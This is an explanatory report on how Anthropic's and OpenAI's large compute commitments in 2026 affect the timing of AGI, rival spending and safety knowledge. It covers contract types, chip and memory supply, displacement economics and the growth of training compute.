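# Do one AGI developer's large capital commitments speed up or slow down the race to general AI?

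## What the commitments are, and what counts as speeding or slowing the race

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Those whose models are among the most capable are called frontier developers, and they include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly on chips, data centers and rented computing power. People disagree about how these promises, or capital commitments, affect the race to AGI. Some think they bring AGI closer and push rivals to spend more. Others think they pay for safety research, or make progress more gradual once AGI is near.

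Not all developers define AGI the same way. *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI's charter defines it as an autonomous system that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is a higher bar than matching a skilled worker, so forecasts that use it should be somewhat later than forecasts that use the definition above.

### What a developer buys

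Compute means computing power. People measure it in chips, arithmetic operations (FLOP) or the electrical capacity of data centers. One gigawatt is roughly the supply of 750,000 American homes. A developer can own chips, lease them or rent time on a cloud company's machines, and most do a mixture. OpenAI trained its GPT-5.5 model in Abilene, Texas, on Nvidia chips in Oracle's cloud, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

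Developers use the chips for training, experiments and inference. Training produces a model, which is a very large set of numbers called weights. The chips run text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. The operations used to train a model are its training compute. Experiments are mostly smaller training runs, in which researchers compare designs, data and methods before committing to a large run. Capability research consists of the experiments and large runs aimed at making models more capable. It also produces algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Inference is running a finished model, either for customers or for the developer's own staff.

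All three consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers together, so they compete for the same hardware. A chip used to answer customers' questions in the afternoon can run an experiment at night. The jobs also overlap, since one common kind of training has the model attempt tasks, which is inference, and then adjusts the weights according to how well it did. But a large training run needs thousands of chips with very fast links between them, and some hardware suits inference better. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a deal with Nvidia specifically for inference compute. Still, a developer that signs a contract for compute to serve customers can usually use some of it for research, and vice versa.

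Anthropic's accounts give a sense of the split. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, a figure in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third served customers, by the estimate of Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. So "we are building because customers want it", the explanation that developers most often give, covers the smaller part of Anthropic's recent bill. (Research and development can include safety experiments as well as capability research, and the split does not separate them.)

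Developers sign years ahead partly because waiting is expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term terms, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. The company gave this as one of two main reasons it swung from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that a developer that signs for too much may lack the revenue to pay. He said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible.

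### Six kinds of figure

News stories about AI spending use at least six different kinds of number, often in the same paragraph.

**Money raised** is cash that investors have handed over. Anthropic closed its initial public offering on November 20, 2026, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Some of those shares belonged to existing shareholders, who receive the proceeds from them. Based on the share counts published when the price was set, the company's own part is about $91.6 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI announced $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank in February 2026, and Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported a further $11 billion in November. A developer can raise money long before spending it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its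 S-1*, calculated from Anthropic's October prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

**Money spent** is what a developer has already paid for compute. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You put Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

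**Firm purchase contracts**, which lawyers call take-or-pay, oblige the developer to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the service. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion on these terms. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver capacity, so even a firm contract doesn't mean it already has the chips.

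**"Up to" ceilings** give the most a deal could be worth. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic made a series of agreements with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). The final sum could be far smaller. Nvidia, for example, signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI but ended up with a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

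**Targets shown to investors** are plans that the company can revise without breaking a contract. In July 2026 OpenAI prepared a presentation that put its compute and infrastructure spending at about $856 billion between 2026 and 2030. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) compares these figures, which the Financial Times obtained, with the lower target from February of that year.

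**Spending by partners** is money that other companies spend to provide the developer with compute. Oracle is building data centers for OpenAI and said in November 2026 that it had all the financing it needed, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). In a similar program called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic pays $125.2 billion in rent over five-year leases. Partner spending is easy to count twice, because Oracle's spending on a data center and OpenAI's later payments to Oracle for using it are for the same chips.

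Of these, only money spent by the developer and its partners is evidence of hardware that exists or is being built. Firm contracts are good evidence about the next few years. Ceilings and targets are better evidence of what a developer hopes for, though they may matter a good deal to rivals, who see the announcement before any chips are in place.

### The latest totals

Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The figure comes from the November 10, 2026 amendment to its registration statement, the document a company must file with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Of the total, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly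 all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

OpenAI is still private and has no public filing, so there is no equally authoritative figure for it. The best available number is the $856 billion plan for 2026 to 2030.

Other sources also give totals. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026) uses a tracker that adds up signed contracts. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) repeats The Information's tally of Anthropic's announced deals. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) draws its total from the first version of Anthropic's filing.

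| Developer | Total | Date | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $900.9 billion | November 2026 | Purchase and lease obligations, to 2045 | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic | $671.5 billion | November 2026 | Signed contracts at face value, ceilings included | AIStockWire |
| Anthropic | Up to $750 billion | October 2026 | Cloud purchases plus chip leases | Kahn |
| Anthropic | $542–567 billion | October 2026 | Future compute and infrastructure | Forlini |
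| Anthropic | Up to $517 billion | September 2026 | Announced deals only | Parekh |
| OpenAI | About $856 billion | July 2026 | Planned spending, 2026–2030 | Stan |
| OpenAI | $730.4 billion | November 2026 | Signed contracts at face value, ceilings included | AIStockWire |
| OpenAI | About $1.4 trillion | November 2025 | Cost of about 30 gigawatts | Goldman |

The totals differ partly because they date from different times. Anthropic's commitment to Google grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first filing and the first amendment. But Kahn's and Forlini's upper figures are $183 billion apart, even though both wrote about the same document for the same magazine on the same day. The totals also depend heavily on whether they include chip leases, how they treat ceilings, and how many years they cover.

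Deals announced in units of power add more guesswork, because their dollar cost depends on an assumed price per gigawatt. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to take 457 megawatts from the cloud company TensorWave over six years. OpenAI's 2025 figures work out at about $47 billion a gigawatt, and at that price the TensorWave capacity would cost about $21 billion to build.

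Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments runs to 2045, while OpenAI's $856 billion plan ends in 2030, so the totals don't show that Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI. Over roughly the same years, to the end of 2030, Anthropic has committed $451.6 billion, against the $856 billion OpenAI plans. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic's figure counts only what it has already signed, and it will probably sign more. Mowshowitz expected it to do so in October, when the commitments stood at roughly $800 billion.

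### Arrival date, rival effort and safety knowledge

People who say that a capital commitment speeds up the "race" may mean any of three outcomes.

The arrival date is the day the first developer has AGI. Rival effort is the money, compute and staff that the other developers put into reaching AGI, along with their readiness to cut corners. Economists call efforts strategic complements if more effort by one firm leads its rivals to do more, and strategic substitutes if it leads them to do less. Safety knowledge at arrival is how much researchers understand, on the day AGI arrives, about making such systems do what people intend, noticing when they don't, and containing them. It depends on how fast researchers learn and how long they have.

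A single commitment can bring AGI sooner while also reducing rivals' effort and increasing the safety knowledge available when AGI arrives. For example, a developer might sign a contract for two extra gigawatts (all numbers here are invented). Without the contract, AGI arrives in five years and safety researchers add ten units of useful knowledge a year, for a total of fifty. With the contract, AGI arrives in four and a half years. A rival that wanted the same chips cannot get them and shelves a data center, so rival effort falls. The developer gives part of its new compute to safety experiments, which raises the field's output to twelve units a year, for a total of fifty-four when AGI arrives.

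If the new compute raises safety output to only ten and a half units a year, researchers have about forty-seven units when AGI arrives, fewer than if the developer had never signed. To break even, the yearly rate must be multiplied by at least the ratio of the old waiting time to the new one, here 5 ÷ 4.5, an increase of about 11%. Now suppose the boost is as large as first assumed, but the rival takes the contract as a sign that AGI is close, borrows heavily, and matches the purchase from another supplier. Rival effort rises, AGI arrives in four years instead of four and a half, and the safety total drops to forty-eight.

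Nobody can count safety knowledge in units, and the value of a year of it may depend on when it comes. If researchers learn most from studying models that are close to AGI, the last six months before arrival may be worth more than any six months now, and losing them would do more harm than the arithmetic implies. Whether a developer would give any new compute to safety is also an empirical question. The example does show that "it speeds up the race" can be true of the arrival date and false of the other two.

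### What one developer changes

In each case, the counterfactual effect is the outcome with the commitment minus the outcome if the developer had committed less. The comparison needs a specific figure for "less", because we could know the effect of Anthropic having half its contracts and still know little about the effect of it having none.

We can observe only the world in which the developer made its commitments, so industry-wide trends can mislead people about their effect. Josh You found Anthropic's compute spending growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, and models have become far more capable over the same period. Each company may be driving the other to spend more, and both may be bringing AGI closer. But their spending would also rise together if both were responding to the same customers, cheap capital or research results, and neither cared what the other spent.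 The growth rates also don't show where the chips would otherwise have gone. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute and also compete with it, so if Anthropic had bought less, they could have kept some of that capacity for their own models.

Developers' individual counterfactual effects don't add up to the overall trend, either. If five developers would each take any chips that another gave up, removing one wouldn't change when AGI arrives, but removing all five would delay it by years. Each could then truthfully say that its own spending doesn't speed up AGI, even though the five together account for nearly all the speedup. A developer may also cause much more spending than appears in its own accounts if its contract persuades lenders and competitors that AGI is near.

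The main mechanism behind the view that commitments speed up the race comes from OpenAI, which offers it as a reason to build. In its April 2026 statement, OpenAI described a flywheel in which more compute makes better models, better models bring more use and revenue, and the revenue pays for more compute. Greg Brockman, its president, told Goldman there was "no bend in the scaling laws", the regular pattern by which larger training runs give better models. The flywheel also puts pressure on rivals, because no developer wants to be without one. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as a claim that the company will lose to its competitors unless it gets AI to improve AI.

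Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that an early AGI could be safer because there would be less compute overhang, meaning installed compute that isn't advancing capabilities yet but could later produce a sudden jump. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". The company has argued since 2023 that much safety research requires working with the most capable models, which are expensive to build. Neither argument depends on AGI arriving later. Altman accepts an earlier date in return for slower progress afterwards, and Anthropic's argument is about how much researchers will know by the time AGI arrives.

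## How contracts become working chips, and whose chips they would have been

When a developer signs a contract for compute, the supplier gets the chips either from extra production or from someone who would otherwise have had them. How much the commitment can bring AGI closer, and how soon, depends partly on how many chips come from each source.

### From a signature to a working chip

Developers rarely order chips from the factory that makes them. When Anthropic signs a contract with Google, Google orders more of its own processors. Oracle, which is building data centers for OpenAI, buys chips from Nvidia. Most of these orders end up at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers in factories called fabs.

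The processor then needs memory. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is ordinary memory chips (DRAM) stacked and wired together so that data can move quickly. TSMC mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a densely wired base, using an advanced packaging process called CoWoS. Server makers build the packaged chips into racks, which go into a data center with cooling, networking and a lot of electricity. For a large site, the local utility has to check that its lines, substations and power plants can handle the load, and often has to build more.

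A shortage at any step holds up the rest. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging was in such short supply that it was limiting his customers' growth. Installation is one of the few steps that have become much quicker. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to turn delivered hardware into a paid service in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year.

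### Lead times

An earlier Epoch AI article estimated how long a developer must wait between planning a project and using it, at different scales of investment.

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
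| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Building a new fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The article summarizes these figures as about one extra year for every tenfold increase in compute. This roughly matches the table, where the wait grows from nothing to four or five years between $30 million and $300 billion, which is four tenfold steps. But later in the article, the main estimate is eight months and four months is considered plausible, so a year is only a rough estimate. Individual projects also vary a lot. Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data center, in Memphis, in 122 days, while Meta expects its Hyperion site to take four to five years.

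Epoch AI concluded that growth in developers' compute would soon slow. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Accounting for longer lead times, Epoch AI moved that date to about 2035. It assumed that investors build in stages and wait to see what each stage earns before paying for the next, so the waits add up to a long delay.

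Evidence from 2026 fits the estimated physical lead times fairly well. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene within about two years of the start of construction there. In remarks that SemiWiki published, Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, which is close to Epoch's figure. OpenAI's plans are more ambitious. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* reports that OpenAI's 3.2-gigawatt site in Georgia should come online in 2028. At the $47 billion a gigawatt implied by OpenAI's 2025 figures, the site would cost about $150 billion, and Epoch's table would suggest a wait closer to four years than two for a project of that size. But 2028 is a target, and the site may use chips from fabs that TSMC was already building.

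But the predicted slowdown hasn't appeared. OpenAI's data center capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. In May 2026, outside forecasters expected it to reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, about two and a half to three times the level a year earlier. Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026 and $6 billion in the second, and You's estimate for the third was nearly $10 billion. Some of this increase reflects higher prices, but long lead times don't seem to be holding Anthropic back.

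Developers avoided the delay partly by signing new contracts before earlier ones had delivered. They also rented chips that others had already installed. Short-term compute made up about half of Anthropic's third-quarter spending. In the spring it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI for up to $15 billion a year. Renting let Anthropic skip most of the two or three years of lead time that Epoch's table gives for that scale.

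A developer can grow faster by renting chips only while others have chips to give up, so this doesn't work for the world as a whole.

### The developers' share of the world's compute

At the end of 2025, the five AI developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimated that the equivalent of 12 to 16 million Nvidia H100 chips was running then, out of about 20 million sold. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, or 10–15% of the running total, and Anthropic probably used over a million. Together they had 15–20%, or 20–30% with xAI included, and the AI labs inside Google and Meta may have used another 15%. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running models that anyone can download, and other uses such as the systems that choose what people see on social media. Epoch describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual data.

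The leaders' share of the world's computing power is rising. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled each year. OpenAI's electrical capacity grew more slowly than its computing power because newer chips do more per watt. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power between them and both growth rates continue, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. At that point they could grow only about as fast as the world's supply. Epoch calculates that to sustain fourfold growth then, worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

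### How much of an order is new

Displacement is the number of a developer's extra chips that would otherwise have gone to other buyers. A simple model of supply and demand shows what determines this number.

Suppose a developer adds a fixed order, q, and will pay whatever the chips cost. The price rises by some percentage, p, until the market can fill the order. Let s be the extra output that suppliers produce for each 1% rise in price, and d the quantity that other buyers give up for each 1% rise, with q, s and d all measured as percentages of the total market. The extra output and the chips given up must together equal the order:

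sp + dp = q, so p = q / (s + d)

The new supply is sp = q × s/(s + d), so a fraction s/(s + d) of the order is new supply and the remaining d/(s + d) comes from other buyers.

Suppose a 1% price rise increases supply by 0.5% (s = 0.5) and reduces other buyers' demand by 1% (d = 1). An order equal to 3% of the market then raises the price by 2%. Suppliers produce an extra 1% of the market, which fills one third of the order, and the other two thirds comes from chips that other buyers give up. These numbers are illustrative, and the true values for AI chips could be very different.

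Only the ratio of s to d affects the split. If both were a tenth as large, the developer would still get a third of its order from new production, but the price would have to rise ten times as much.

### How tight supply was in 2026

Memory gives the best evidence on s, because its price moves freely. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, citing Counterpoint Research, reports that DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%. If both figures cover the same year, the average price rose to about four and a half times its earlier level, and s is roughly 0.03. Even if shipments had grown by 20%, s would be only about 0.13. With d at 1, between 3% and 12% of an extra order would then be new supply.

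This estimate is crude because it attributes the whole price rise to demand, when makers have also been moving production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. The assumption that d is 1 is also unsafe. Phone and PC shipments fell only about 20% while memory prices more than quadrupled, which suggests that some buyers find memory hard to do without. Others put less memory in each machine, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26*. If d were 0.1 and s were 0.03, almost a quarter of an order would be new supply, though at a very high price.

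Memory makers can't respond faster because they need new factories. SK Hynix, Nvidia's main supplier of HBM, is building some, but they probably won't ease the shortage before late 2027, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. Supply Chain Connect's *AI Boom Drives a Memory Shortage* reports that Micron's new factories should open in 2027 or 2028. On its July earnings call, Samsung said it expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028 (Chen 2026, *Samsung*).

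Meanwhile the largest buyers, AI companies and cloud providers, have been reserving memory under three- to five-year agreements that cover up to 70% of the makers' capacity, according to *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026). By the end of July, Samsung had signed five-year deals with five large data center customers and was close to signing with five more, according to *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026), which doesn't name them. A buyer with a binding contract for a fixed quantity can't easily cut back when the price goes up. The cutbacks then fall on whoever buys the remaining 30% or so, and an extra order raises the price more than it would have before.

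Processors are different because TSMC doesn't ration them by price alone. Wei said in July that customers couldn't survive a fourfold or fivefold increase and that he didn't want to squeeze them out of the market. TSMC may still charge more for packaging, but the increase described in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* is small next to the one in memory. When the price stays below the market-clearing level, some buyers go without chips they would have paid for, and TSMC in effect decides which buyers those are. Wei insists that TSMC doesn't play favorites, as quoted in Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*. But according to Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026), Nvidia and Apple dominate its most advanced capacity, and Amazon has recently gained more of it for its own AI chips. The formula is less useful here. Over a few months,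 when TSMC can't make more chips, an extra order that it agrees to fill displaces other orders almost one for one.

Electricity seems to have been a smaller constraint on the total in 2026, though it can delay a particular site. In January TSMC's managers called their own wafer supply the main bottleneck for AI and said the big cloud companies had planned their power five or six years earlier, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC has an interest in saying so, but it also sent a team to the United States to look at power supply and data center progress. In October it reported that demand exceeded supply even after allowing for both, and that 2027 would be tighter than 2026 (박 (2026), *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, covers the call in Korean). Power may matter more later. The energy research firm BloombergNEF forecasts that American data centers will need 194 gigawatts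 by 2035, up from about 56 now, and that the country will be 19 gigawatts short even if many sites generate their own power from gas.

### Why an order can help rivals later

The value of s depends on how long suppliers have to respond. Within a few months, they can do little more than run existing machines harder. With more time, TSMC can convert some older production lines to newer chips and add packaging equipment, which has a lead time of at least seven to nine months (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). New fabs take three to five years to reach full output, so a fab that TSMC starts because of a contract signed in late 2026 would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031.

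If d stays at 1 in the illustrative example and s grows from 0.05 in the first year to 2 after five years, the new part of the order rises from about 5% to two thirds. Rivals therefore lose fewer chips to the developer each year if its order continues.

Suppliers are expanding quickly by their own standards. TSMC's packaging capacity should double from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), and Nvidia and the cloud companies are also turning to other packaging firms. In July TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion and announced another $100 billion for Arizona, without a firm schedule. By October it had nearly 25 building projects under way, had added a fab in Tainan for the first half of 2028, and had moved its second Arizona fab up to the third quarter of 2027 (张, *台积电法说会*,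 in Chinese). TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only about 5–9% a year, but AI compute has grown far faster because each generation of chips does more and AI has taken a larger share of the wafers.

Chipmakers don't automatically build more when demand surges. In October, TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its 2026 capital budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Chipmakers have good reason to be careful, because a fab is useless for most other purposes and past memory booms have ended in gluts. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* describes an industry still wary of building too much.

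Guaranteed orders help with this problem because the buyer takes on part of the risk that demand will fall. High prices also help by supplying the cash. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* forecasts that the three largest memory makers will generate roughly $300 billion from DRAM in 2026 after paying for their investment, more than in the whole previous decade.

Some kinds of commitment probably enlarge supply more than others. Wei told analysts that he believed every customer's forecast but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because the forecasts add up to more than he expects to sell. So TSMC inspects data center sites, down to the racks, to make sure its chips won't sit in a warehouse. A take-or-pay contract backed by a half-finished data center should therefore lead to more new capacity than a commitment to buy "up to" the same amount. TSMC also plans for the whole market,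 so a single developer's contract may change its plans by much less than the contract's face value.

Any fab built with Anthropic's demand in mind can also make chips for OpenAI, Google or a company that doesn't exist yet, and it will still be running when Anthropic's contract ends. If too many suppliers build, chips may become cheap. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the risk of overcapacity in memory. So a large order in 2026 tends to slow rivals for the next two or three years and to supply them better after that. Which effect matters more depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives before about 2029, rivals will mostly have experienced the shortage.

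### Who goes without

The formula treats all other buyers alike, but the effect on the race to AGI depends heavily on who they are. If the developer gets chips that a rival developer would have bought, capability research moves from one company to another, whereas if it gets memory that would have gone into phones, the total available for AI grows.

Suppose that, of the d = 1 in the example, rival developers account for 0.2 and everyone else for 0.8. The developer's order is 3% of the market and raises the price by 2%, so rivals buy less, by 0.4% of the market, and other buyers cut back by 1.6%. Frontier developers as a group gain chips equal to 2.6% of the market, which is 87% of the order, even though only a third of the order is new production. If the remaining chips come from buyers outside the frontier, almost the whole order adds to frontier compute. People who argue that a commitment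 makes little difference because the chips already existed overlook this.

The buyers who have visibly cut back are mostly outside frontier AI. The contract price of one common memory chip for PCs and servers rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Samsung's phone division made an operating loss while its memory business had a record quarter. Altman said on a podcast that it was "quite terrible" for so much of the world's limited DRAM to sit in personal computers, and later said people had taken his remark out of context. There is some sign of the same shift at TSMC. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose 20%, while its smartphone revenue fell 4%.

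Ordinary cloud customers have also lost out. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause. University labs and small startups often respond by running fewer jobs.

High prices are less likely to make rival developers give up chips. The big cloud companies, several of which have their own frontier models, have accepted higher memory prices to secure supply, as Evertiq (2026) reported from TrendForce's data. But developers can't always buy the compute they want. Greg Brockman said OpenAI has to make "hard decisions on what models we actually train" because compute is short. Anthropic presumably has some of the compute OpenAI lacks, and vice versa.

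Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, is the clearest case of chips passing from one frontier developer to another. But xAI loses less than Anthropic gains, because xAI chose to rent the site out, gets up to $15 billion a year under the wider deal, and was planning to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

Who loses supply to a new order also depends on which production step is the bottleneck. When memory is scarce, AI companies can outbid phone makers for it. CoWoS packaging goes mostly into AI processors, so when it is scarce, an extra order has to come at the expense of other AI buyers. Many of those are still cloud customers and smaller companies. As OpenAI and Anthropic take a larger share of the world's compute, fewer such buyers will be left, and more of each new order will have to come out of other frontier developers' supply.

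## What the growth of training compute shows

Extra chips bring AGI closer only if they make models more capable. People who expect this usually point out, with good evidence, that larger training runs predictably produce better models and that the compute used for the largest runs has grown four- or fivefold a year. But in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures suggesting that larger training runs explain less of the recent progress than most outsiders had thought.

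### Scaling laws

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. It then practices tasks such as coding problems in reinforcement learning (RL).

Researchers measure the success of pretraining by its loss, also known as log-perplexity. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a 25% chance would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

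In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls smoothly as training compute rises. A common form of the law is:

L = E + A × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain with any amount of compute, because human writing is partly unpredictable. Researchers find A and b by training many smaller models and fitting a curve to the results. The law assumes that the developer uses extra compute sensibly, by making the model larger and training it on more text.

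Suppose, for illustration, that E is 1.7, b is 0.15, and a run of 10^25 operations reaches a loss of 2.0. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the part of the loss above E by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71.

| Training compute | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 0.300 | 2.000 |
| 10^26 | 0.212 | 1.912 |
| 10^27 | 0.150 | 1.850 |

Increasing training compute from 10^26 to 10^27 operations takes ten times as many extra operations as increasing it from 10^25 to 10^26, and reduces the loss by less. This is why developers who rely on scaling need budgets that grow by multiples.

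The formula also holds the training method fixed. If a new method is three times as efficient, the developer gets the loss that the old method would have reached with 3C. Researchers call 3C the effective compute. Someone who sees only the final loss can't tell whether the developer tripled its compute or found a method three times as efficient.

### How fast training compute has grown

A language model's training compute, in operations, is roughly six times its number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^23 operations. When developers keep these numbers secret, outsiders have to estimate them from other clues.

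Epoch AI has collected estimates of training compute for notable models, meaning those that were highly cited, set a record on a recognized test, had many users or mattered historically. It fitted exponential trends to compute by publication date and resampled the data a thousand times to see how much the results varied.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
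| The ten largest at each date | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| The ten largest at each date | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| The ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
| OpenAI's largest | 2017 to May 2024 | 5× | 3–10× |

Epoch AI puts the overall growth in training compute at four- to fivefold a year. As a check, it started from GPT-3 and projected forward at fourfold a year. This gave 10^25 operations for the largest model in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4 × 10^25 in December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Epoch's direct estimates for those two models are close to the projection, at 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25.

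The long-run trend is more certain than the recent one. For February 2022 to May 2024 alone, the estimate is 4.4-fold growth a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8. The slowdown around 2018 also depends on choices such as whether to count two Go-playing systems that used unusual amounts of compute. Epoch suggests that before 2018 researchers ran small experiments on hardware that could have supported much larger ones, and that after that, runs above about 10^22 operations required large dedicated clusters. Epoch isn't confident in this explanation, but if it is right, money has been a serious constraint only since about 2018.

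### How much of the growth money bought

A training run can use more operations because the developer spends more on chips, each dollar buys more computing speed, or the run lasts longer. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that spending on the largest cluster grows about threefold a year, which accounts for part of the 4.6-fold annual growth in compute. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that computing speed per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year and the length of runs 1.4-fold.

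These parts multiply, so the natural way to divide the credit is by their logarithms.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More spending on the cluster | About 3× | 63% |
| Longer runs | 1.4× | 19% |
| More computing speed per dollar | 1.35× | 17% |

The three rates multiply to about 5.7, more than the 4.6 they are supposed to explain, probably because they come from different samples. If we instead attribute to spending only the growth that the other two factors don't explain, spending grew 2.4-fold a year and accounts for 58% of the total growth. So higher spending on clusters accounts for roughly 60% of the growth. The number of chips grew more slowly than spending, since newer chips usually cost more each.

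For a developer that rents its compute, spending should account for an even larger share of the growth in training compute. Running a cluster for 40% longer costs 40% more in rent, which isn't reflected in the cluster's purchase price. Counting longer runs as spending brings the share to about 80%.

Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer that starts a very long run locks itself into the chips and methods it had at the beginning. A developer that wants the best model it can have by a fixed date must start a run of T years T years before then. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the run's effective compute is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. With methods improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.4, and the best length is about 8.6 months. Epoch's estimate is the same, with an interval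 from about 6 to 14 months. Extending the trend in 38 large language models, Epoch expects runs to reach this limit around May 2027, although any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible.

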